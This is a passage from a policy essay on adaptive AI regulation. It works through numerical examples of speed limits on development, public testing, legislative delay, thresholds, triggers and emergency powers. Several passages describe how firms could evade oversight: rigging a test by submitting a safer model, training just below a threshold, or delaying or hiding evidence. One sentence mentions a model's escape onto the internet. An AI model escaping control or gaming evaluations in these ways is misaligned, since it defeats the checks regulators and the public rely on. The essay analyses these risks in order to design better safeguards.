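where μₙ is her belief in safety after n steps and V is society's expected payoff. Her decision to stop at n can depend only on what she has learned by then.

In the earlier example, where a harmful technology does more damage with each step and the chance of safety is 80 per cent, the best fixed limit is two steps, which guarantees 7. Suppose a public laboratory can test the technology after the second step. The test passes every safe technology and catches half of the harmful ones. If the technology fails, development ends. If it passes, which happens 90 per cent of the time, the regulator's estimate of the chance of safety rises to 89 per cent and she raises the limit to five steps.

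| What moves the limit | Society's expected result if the firm has no extra knowledge |
|---|---|
| There is no limit, and the firm takes 13 steps | −169 |
| Nothing: the limit stays at two steps | 7 |
| A pass in the public test raises it to five | 13 |
| A reassuring report from the firm raises it to five | −5 |
| A pass in a test that the firm has rigged raises it to five | −5 |

The regulator also considers what she expects to learn. If the laboratory could run its test only after a third step, she would allow that step even though it loses 1 on average, because the chance to continue after a pass is worth 2.5.

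The limit must not depend on the firm's reports, because the firm wants to continue in cases where society would stop. At a belief of 0.8 it wants 13 steps, so it will send whatever report raises the limit. It may not have to lie, since it can truthfully say that the technology is probably safe. In the worst case the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so its report increases risk and gives the regulator no new information.

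A regulator can still use evidence from the firm if she can check it. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their moving limit to clinical trials, in which a drug company may test its product on more people in each phase unless the interim results worry the regulator. But their theorem takes the regulator's source of information as given. If a firm sends the laboratory a safer model than its real one, she will raise the limit because of a test that gave her no information about the real model.

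How far the regulator can safely move the limit depends on how good public testing is. If the laboratory caught only one harmful technology in ten, a pass would raise the regulator's belief from 0.8 to just 0.816, which is too low to justify a third step. Bullock (2026) writes that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although most frontier developers are American. Winter and Bullock would begin by establishing the American centre in law, widening its mandate and increasing its funding.

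The theorem supports Winter and Bullock's spending on expertise better than it supports their light start. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator starts with a limit and needs evidence to loosen it, while Winter and Bullock's government starts with no limit and needs evidence to impose one. If no evidence arrives, the firm in the example stops after two steps under the first plan and 13 under the second, so a firm that can suppress evidence would much prefer the second.

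A law could reduce this difference by setting its first limit above the level of today's models, so that it would place little burden on developers until their models approached it. Winter and Bullock recommend rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, which they call if-then commitments, but they warn that a rigid rule written too early may restrict the wrong thing.

### Can the rule arrive in time?

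Tightening oversight later works only if the new rule is in place before the harm occurs. If capability doubles every four months and a rule takes twelve months to pass, capability will double three times in that period, so systems will be eight times as capable as those that prompted the rule. In general, if capability doubles every d months and a rule takes T months to pass, systems will be 2^(T/d) times as capable by the time it passes.

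The best argument for preparing early is that it shortens T. An agency that already had experts and legal powers might write a rule in six months, when systems would be 2.8 times as capable. A government that first spent three years building the agency would finish the rule after three and a half years, when systems would be about 1,450 times as capable if the pace held.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would lengthen d instead. If the law let developers double capability only once a year, systems would become only twice as capable in the twelve months it took to make a rule.

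A model that is eight times as capable is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. It might write software much faster but be no better at helping somebody make a virus, or it might have become capable enough to give useful help. To have a rule ready when a danger appears, legislators would have to start work when systems were an eighth as capable as those that pose it. At that stage, opponents of the rule could honestly say that the evidence looked thin.

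Thresholds can also become outdated when nobody is acting in bad faith. In 2024 Californian legislators passed SB 1047, which covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models the law covers, because an agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had allowed this. Legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure startups, which would otherwise have had to trust the agency not to extend the law to them.

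A promise not to regulate carries a similar risk. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would originally have lasted ten years, but the final version shortened it to five. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 33,000 in five years.

### What could a firm do while the rules are light?

A firm acting in bad faith has a strong reason to delay the evidence that would lead to stricter rules. If those rules would cost it $50 million a month, delaying them for a year would save it $600 million, far more than the $1 million maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. Even a short delay matters, because capability grows by about half in ten weeks at the assumed pace, and OpenAI took at least that long to disclose one model's escape onto the internet. A law could remove much of the advantage of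 delay by tightening automatically when a required test result is missing.

A firm can also stay just below a threshold. If stricter duties begin at a score of 70 on a test, the firm can train its model to score 69 without making it any safer. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* recommends "plural triggers", which would make this harder because a firm would have to keep several measures low at once. They would also cause more false alarms, since an error in any one measure could trigger the stricter duties.

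Developers already have their own triggers but mostly apply them internally. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies resist precise public triggers because vague ones leave managers more freedom. The paper proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans for responding to specified emergencies. A company could post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. If acting would cost $300 million and outsiders would notice only half of all failures, the bond would have to be at least $600 million. The company could still choose a trigger it never expected to reach, so someone else would have to judge whether the plan was strict enough.

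Given enough time, a firm can become too important to restrain. Suppose that withdrawing a dangerous model would prevent 40 units of expected harm. In the first year, the withdrawal would cause 5 units of harm by disrupting hospitals and government offices, and that harm doubles every year as more of them come to depend on the model. After three years it reaches 40, and even an honest regulator gains nothing by using its legal power to withdraw the model. A firm that foresaw this could sell the model to hospitals below cost so that they come to depend on it sooner.

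Governments can lose leverage as customers too. According to Lawfare, some leading American technology companies now depend little on federal contracts and research money. Nvidia, the chip maker, reports no revenue from prime government contracts. Chip companies have fiercely resisted export controls that threaten their sales to China. A frontier developer with customers worldwide could also be hard to influence through purchasing.

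Halting work in protest should be less effective. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the regulator follows their reasoning, a firm cannot win a looser quota by stopping early. When a firm that is bolder than society stops below the limit, the regulator infers that society would also have wanted to stop by then. A real official who feared losing jobs or tax revenue might still give in.

### Triggers, expiry clauses and emergency powers

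Officials can also abuse a system designed to change. Bullock concedes that, to a libertarian, building up the state's capacity may look like giving it new powers and hoping it doesn't invent reasons to use them. Bullock cannot promise that officials will never misuse those powers, or that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to need them. A legislature can partly settle in advance when the powers are needed, but each way of doing so means trusting somebody.

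| | Whom it trusts | How a firm could escape | How an official could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that tightens automatically | Those who write the trigger and those who measure it | Stay just below it or distort the measurement | Measure a disliked firm more harshly |
| Rule that expires unless renewed | Future legislators | Lobby to block renewal | Exaggerate a danger to win renewal |
| Standing emergency power | The official who holds it and every successor | Hide the emergency | Declare one for political reasons, or never end it |

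An automatic rule is fast and leaves officials little to decide. If it took effect within a month of a test result, the systems it applied to would be only about 1.2 times as capable as those tested. But nobody can correct a badly chosen trigger when it is set off, even if everyone can see that the alarm is false.

The same device can restrain a regulator who never relaxes a limit. If she keeps the limit at two steps after a passed test in the example, society gets 7 instead of 13, and nobody sees the missing benefit. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) suggests thinking of regulation as a technology with its own opportunities and risks. A law could state which public test results loosen the limit as well as which ones tighten it. This would be cruder than Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota, which follows everything the regulator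 believes, but outsiders could read the published rule, whereas they cannot inspect her beliefs.

An expiry clause instead requires supporters of an unnecessary rule to win a new vote to keep it, but useful rules can lapse too. If a necessary rule faces a vote every two years and has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each one, its chance of still being in force after three votes is only 51 per cent. In a legislature that passes few laws, a developer that wants the rule to lapse may only need to delay the vote.

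Emergency powers are the fastest of the three, but Winter and Bullock deliberately leave any large expansion of them out of their plan. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. They also acknowledge that a government might need to take the same actions in a real emergency. But speed is of limited use against a firm that hides the emergency, because even officials who can act within a day must first know there is a reason to.

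A time limit would make an emergency power safer. For example, an order to stop a release could lapse after 90 days unless the legislature confirmed it, and the law could bar officials from reissuing it without new evidence. Capability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in those 90 days, compared with a factor of eight in the time legislators would take to pass an ordinary rule. The firm could release the model if the legislature didn't vote, so the delay would protect the public only if somebody used it to test the model.

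A legislature worried about both developers and officials could let officials' emergency powers expire while keeping its published limits on developers in force. Blocking a vote would then neither free a developer from the limits nor extend the officials' extra powers. But the law would need a way to loosen the limits without new legislation, such as passing a public test, or they could outlast the danger that justified them.
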